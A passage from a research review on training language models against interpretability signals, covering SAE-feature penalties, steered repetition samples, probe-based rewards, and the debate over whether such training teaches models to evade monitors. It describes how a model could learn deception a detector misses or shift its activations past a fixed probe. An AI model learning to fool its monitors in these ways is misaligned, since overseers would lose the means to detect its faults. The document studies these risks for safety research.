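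An inoculated model may also keep the trait and show it only under certain prompts. Riché and colleagues found that instructions that negated the inoculation prompt, or merely shared its keywords, could bring the unwanted behaviour back. As an alternative, they trained a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, held them fixed while the model learned its task, then discarded them. The simplest version of this method left fewer and weaker triggers.

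### Penalising features during fine-tuning

Another option is to add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever an unwanted feature becomes too active. *Qwen-Scope* does this to reduce language mixing, such as Chinese text in an English answer. Ordinary SFT doesn't directly discourage these rare mistakes because its training examples don't contain them.

To find a feature for Chinese, the Qwen team subtracted each feature's average activation on other languages from its average on Chinese text. In all five models they examined, when a response switched to Chinese, the feature's pre-activation (its score before the top-k rule) rose over the tokens leading up to the switch and peaked where the Chinese began. The feature is part of the cause of the switch as well as an early sign of it, since subtracting its direction just beforehand made switching less common, while subtracting the direction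 for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

Intervening at every token would be inconvenient in use, so the team built the correction into training. For text in language $j$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i(h) - \alpha_j\big)\Big]$$

where $f_i(h)$ is the pre-activation of one of the Chinese features, $\alpha_j$ is its usual level in language $j$, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The usual level can be below zero. If it is −2 and the feature rises to −0.5, the penalty is 1.5, whereas a threshold at zero would have missed the rise. The penalty skips text that is meant to be in Chinese.

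With 210,000 training examples, these were the shares of responses that slipped into Chinese:

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.81% | 0.96% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.66% | 0.70% |
| SFT with a different penalty | 0.53% | 0.70% |
| SFT with the SAE penalty | 0.22% | 0.66% |

The SAE penalty clearly helped the smaller model, but in the larger one it was barely better than the alternatives. It did better on Korean, where the rate fell from 0.36% to zero in the smaller model and from 0.43% to 0.07% in the larger. The SAE penalty had the lowest rate in 11 of 12 comparisons across both Qwen3 models, three languages and two training-set sizes.

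The results for general performance are mixed, though the Qwen team describe it as maintained or slightly improved. In a run with 110,000 examples, the 8B model scored about 2 points lower than with ordinary SFT on the MMLU knowledge test and 3 points lower on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. The 1.7B model lost 2 points on multilingual mathematics. Other scores rose, so some of these drops may be noise. The team didn't try the same penalty with a dense direction for Chinese, which would have shown whether the penalty needs an SAE.

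Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a similar penalty against emergent misalignment. They find the SAE features by model diffing and steering, much as Wang and colleagues did. During fine-tuning, they run a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For features linked to misalignment, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

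where $z_k$ is the feature's strength in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in the frozen copy. A feature that rises from 2 to 3 costs 1, while one that falls from 2 to 1.5 costs nothing. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty works the other way round.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad advice in fields such as finance and health or to write vulnerable code. They wanted it to learn that narrow fault without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Using features found in the finance model reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields. Success on the narrow task fell by 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

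This is the best result here for using sparse features in a training loss. However, the protection could fade when training continued much longer. To find the features, a developer also needs a model that has already developed the unwanted behavior, unless a published set of features is suitable.

### Steered samples against repetition

A penalty isn't suitable when the model also needs the feature for legitimate work. The Qwen team had this problem with endless repetition, where a model gets stuck writing the same text. To find the features involved, they compared a token's activations at its first and last appearances in a loop. Using the same token ruled out differences due to the word itself. Some features' activations rose sharply when the loop began and stayed high. Amplifying these features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone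 to it.

The features that fired during harmful repetition also fired when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. The team had expected harmful and harmless repetition to use separate features. Penalising the shared features could have damaged the model's ability to do both harmless tasks.

Reinforcement learning can target the behaviour without forbidding the feature, but only if loops occur in training. If a model gets stuck in a loop once in 1,000 responses, a group of eight responses to the same prompt will include a loop less than 1% of the time. The team therefore used steering to produce loops. In each group, the model writes one response with the repetition features amplified and the rest normally. The reward model scores every response, and training makes low-scoring ones less likely.

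They had first tried steering the model towards *better* responses for it to learn from. This failed because steering couldn't produce correct reasoning over many steps, and it risked teaching the model to write unnaturally. Unnatural wording matters much less in a response the model is learning to avoid.

Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters repeated themselves much less after this training. On about 10,000 held-out prompts, the repetition rate dropped early and kept falling to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The models wrote these responses without steering, so what they learned from artificial loops carried over to natural ones.

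Effects on other abilities were mixed. Multilingual mathematics improved by 5.8 points in the largest model, compared with 1.1 under ordinary reinforcement learning. In the 8B model, instruction following fell by 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 under ordinary reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes, because the experiments have no baseline that uses loops made without it. A developer could make such loops by copying one sentence until the response reaches its length limit. Steering may produce loops more like the model's own, and it would be more useful for faults that are harder to create by hand.

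## Whether features stay readable after training on them

A developer may reward a model for low scores on a deception detector to make it deceive less, but the model may instead learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. The reward would then reinforce this hidden deception, and the detector would no longer work as a monitor for it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, later called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Almost all the evidence on whether they are right comes from dense probes.

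### Three ways to lower a score

During training, a detector $D$ scores a response $y$ from the activations $h_\theta(y)$ that the model computes with its current weights $\theta$. An update to the weights can lower $D(h_\theta(y))$ in three ways. The model may write better responses, as the developer intended. It may write different bad responses that the detector misses, such as a false claim phrased the way true ones usually are. Or it may write the same bad responses, but with activations that score lower.

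Suppose a probe raises an alarm for any score above 0, and harmful responses score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training shifts the activations so that every score falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The alarm stops, but the two groups are as far apart as before, so a new probe with a threshold of −3 would separate them equally well. It would be worse if the activations of the two groups converged, because then no probe of that kind could tell them apart.

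Prasad and colleagues' RLFR removes the incentive to change activations, because it computes the score $D(h_{\theta_0}(y))$ using a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$.

Byrnes sees a similar arrangement in the human brain. People feel sympathy for a friend who is suffering far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. But in his account the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs it responds to, so it puts no direct pressure on them to become unreadable.

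Neither arrangement prevents the model from learning to write text that the detector misclassifies. Byrnes added a correction to his post saying that if a system happens to deceive without setting off the alarm, the reward will make that behaviour more common, and may also reinforce partial steps towards it. Such accidents have many chances to occur in reinforcement learning. RLFR, for example, generates 32 replies to each flagged claim. If the probe overrated 1% of bad replies (an invented rate), more than a quarter of groups containing only bad replies would include an overrated one, and the update would favour it over the rest.

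A frozen copy's activations can show whether a claim fits the original model's knowledge, which is enough to detect many hallucinations. But if the trained model develops an intention to deceive that doesn't show in its text, there is no reason to expect that intention to appear in the copy's activations.

### RLFR's probes on the trained model

Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes still worked on the model trained with them. For each flagged claim, they used the probes to choose the best of 32 replies, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, though the test used only one random seed. A developer can therefore deploy the trained model without also running the original.

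The hallucination monitor also worked on the trained model's activations. It had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.61 when corrections were left out of the running text. The monitor's classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data, but for that test Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended. The two results are too different to show whether training weakened the monitor.

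Prasad and colleagues' experiment shows that 360 steps of reinforcement learning didn't scramble the model's representations as a side effect. It can't show that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, as their online summary concludes, because the frozen copy meant that the model gained nothing by changing its representations.

There is also some evidence that the model didn't mainly learn to exploit the probes' mistakes. Gemini, which checked claims with web search, found fewer false claims after training, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising at the last step. A separate text judge rejected unreadable and off-topic replies, which removed the crudest exploits. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its check wasn't independent. Prasad and colleagues say the model could plausibly start to evade the probes with further optimisation,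 and call the result "only a first data point".

### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads activations from the model being trained. The training signal also passes backwards through the probe, so training directly adjusts the model to change those activations. All the probes are trained on labelled examples. Some use a sparse encoder that resembles an SAE's but learns to separate the labelled classes instead of reconstructing activations.

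For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which its developers hadn't trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. For honesty, they used Qwen3 14B, which reasons before answering.

At each training step, the model responds to eight prompts of each kind, and the loss is

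$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of response tokens and $z_k(h_t)$ is the score that probe $k$ gives to token $t$, with positive scores indicating harm or dishonesty. The first term reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

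The researchers either kept the probes fixed or updated them after every step. To update a probe, they ran the current model over the original labelled responses and trained the probe further on the new activations. A fixed probe keeps the same weights but reads activations that training can change, so it differs from RLFR's frozen copy.

Fixed probes failed as the objection predicts. Their loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale for every model and type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together across the probe's boundary, much as in the example above. Such a shift is an easy way to lower the loss, which penalises high probe scores on all responses, including harmless ones.

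Updating the probes prevents that shortcut, because the boundary moves with the activations when they all shift. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially while general performance stayed within 5% of the original. Honesty on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. These figures are probably a little high because the researchers chose the best training step using the same 100 MASK prompts, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that choice.

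They then trained new linear probes on the finished models. These are the AUCs at each model's most readable layer:

| Model and behaviour | Before training | After training on one linear probe | After training on 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, honesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Harmfulness was about as readable in the models trained on fixed probes. A developer who trained a model this way would lose the original probe as a monitor and gain little from the training, but could still build a new one.

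This is good evidence that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they read it, but weaker evidence that a monitor would catch what they still do wrong. The new probes were tested on held-out responses from the original datasets, not on responses the trained models wrote. On MASK, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, a new probe's AUC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The probes may also respond partly to subject matter. When the trained Llama answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

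That recipe also shows that a probe can penalise a bad response without specifying a good one. The models trained on updated harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they changed the subject, gave instructions too empty to use or, especially in Mistral's case, produced broken text. The honesty training had no such side effect. Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and it more often challenged false premises or admitted what it had previously concealed.

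Seven months earlier, Nanda had predicted in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that regularly retraining a probe would make the training more effective but would be riskier for monitoring. A model that evades one fixed probe may still be readable by another, but each new probe adds pressure against being readable by any probe. The Zurich and Tübingen results support his prediction about effectiveness. They offer little support for his prediction about monitoring, since readability barely fell, though some later layers became harder to read when the researchers trained a completely new probe after every step. But the runs lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, far too few to rule out the gradual loss that Nanda describes.

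### A weakened refusal direction

Training can also make a direction less useful even when the direction isn't used as a score. Bhalla and colleagues used a dense refusal direction to steer models during DPO, then added the same direction to the finished models at different strengths and measured how often they refused. The direction had less effect on models that had been steered on the chosen responses during training. Recomputing it from the trained model recovered only part of the effect.

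Their explanation is that the training data rewarded compliance with harmful requests while the steering discouraged it, so the model could lower its loss by becoming less sensitive to the steering. When they steered on the rejected responses instead, the direction kept more of its effect, as it did in models trained with reward shaping or data filtering.

This test measures whether a direction can still *cause* refusals. The direction might still detect them, so the result doesn't show that a monitor would have failed. But it suggests that developers should recheck any direction used for steering during training before relying on it afterwards.

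### Sparse features as a robot's reward

The most direct evidence on sparse features comes from robotics. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 abstract, tests SAE features from Octo-Base, a robot-control model. The features reflected the task and its current phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then had the model generate several short action sequences and chose the one with the highest feature-based reward.

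This raised the reward well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as when sequences were chosen at random or by random features. It succeeded in all four when the model ran normally, and in three when the researchers sampled actions with their own procedure but without the reward.

With four episodes, a difference of two or three could be chance. Still, the model's weights never changed, so its representations couldn't have shifted, and the experiment isolates the problem of misread outputs. Features associated with success in ordinary behaviour may stop indicating it once a search looks for actions that score highly. The experiment can't show whether sparse features remain readable after training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on misalignment features comes closer, since its protection could fade in long training runs, but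 they measured the model's behaviour, not how well the features worked as detectors.

### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire raised $150 million and published a plan to use interpretability to guide training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes a model learning mathematics from text written in pirate slang. SAE features can show which parts of an update concern mathematics and which concern pirates, and McGrath wants developers to be able to keep only the mathematics.

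A commenter on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* objected to a company whose business is to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, because they expected this to make interpretability harder overall. In the discussion of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, one participant pointed out that Goodfire's approach differs from penalising "bad thoughts" because it selects which parts of an update to apply. Another replied that this would help only if people could correctly interpret every part, since the training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they don't understand.

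Goodfire accepts much of the warning. McGrath writes that naive training against a probe does teach a model to evade it. He says that deleting an SAE feature's direction from each update also fails eventually, because the model finds another way to express the concept. He proposes methods that don't oppose what the model is learning from the data, such as RLFR's use of a frozen copy. He also suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing, with faster ones such as SAEs for training and slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for a final audit. But he acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together, and that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

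In the discussion with the critic, McGrath said he would endorse using such methods on a frontier model only with a strong method for separating training from testing. The critic called this a substantial update and agreed that research on such separation would be valuable. But they still doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, citing its commercial incentives and past use of non-disparagement agreements. McGrath thought leading AI companies were unlikely customers but didn't promise to refuse their business.

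Nanda thinks the research should go ahead even if developers never use it on frontier models. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Training on activations might also help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only when watched. He adds that interpretability hasn't yet proved reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

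One reply to Nanda urged caution because a developer who trains on activations may have nothing independent left to check, whereas one who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and then the activations. The commenter also feared that AI companies would adopt any method that seemed to work unless someone proved it harmful. Nanda answered that "activations" covers many tools, and that non-linear probes might still work after linear ones fail. The Zurich and Tübingen study tested the reverse case and found that linear probes still worked after training against non-linear ones.

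The critics are right that a detector used in training can't also be used to certify the result. The experiments so far don't support a ban on studying such training, but they are much too short and small to justify relying on it for a frontier model.

### Safeguards

Behavioural checks have the best support. The models were still harmful even though the fixed probes' loss of zero suggested complete success, and this was discovered only when a separate judge read the responses. Developers should run such checks throughout training and use a judge that didn't supply the detector's labels.

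Keeping a separate detector for the audit has had only limited testing. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, new probes worked after training, but they were all linear and read the same kind of activations as the probes used in training. Goodfire's proposal to audit with a different kind of tool is untested. The audit detector also has to be kept out of decisions about training, not just out of the gradients. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the detector gives a good result, the detector has become part of the training signal.

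Periodic relabelling would address the problem of misread text. The updated probes in the Zurich and Tübingen study always reused the original labelled responses, so they could adapt to changes in the model's activations but not learn about new kinds of bad response. To catch those, a developer could regularly send some of the model's latest responses to a more reliable judge and add the results to the detector's training data. Prasad and colleagues suggest, as future work, calling a more expensive judge whenever the probe is uncertain. That would miss responses that the probe confidently overrates, so the sample sent to the judge should include high-scoring ones.

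Relabelling a sample of high-scoring replies need not cost much. If 1% of these replies were bad, a random sample of 300 would include at least one bad reply about 95% of the time. At the $0.035 per search that Prasad and colleagues assume, checking 300 replies every 30 steps would add about $126 to a run of 360 steps. None of these experiments tested whether such relabelling would keep a detector reliable.

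*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes keeping the version of the model from before any training that uses interpretability tools, evaluating that version, and trusting the new one no more than the old. The company would also have to make the old version as available to the public as the new one. The training hasn't affected the old version's activations, but auditing that version can't reveal faults that only the new one has learned.
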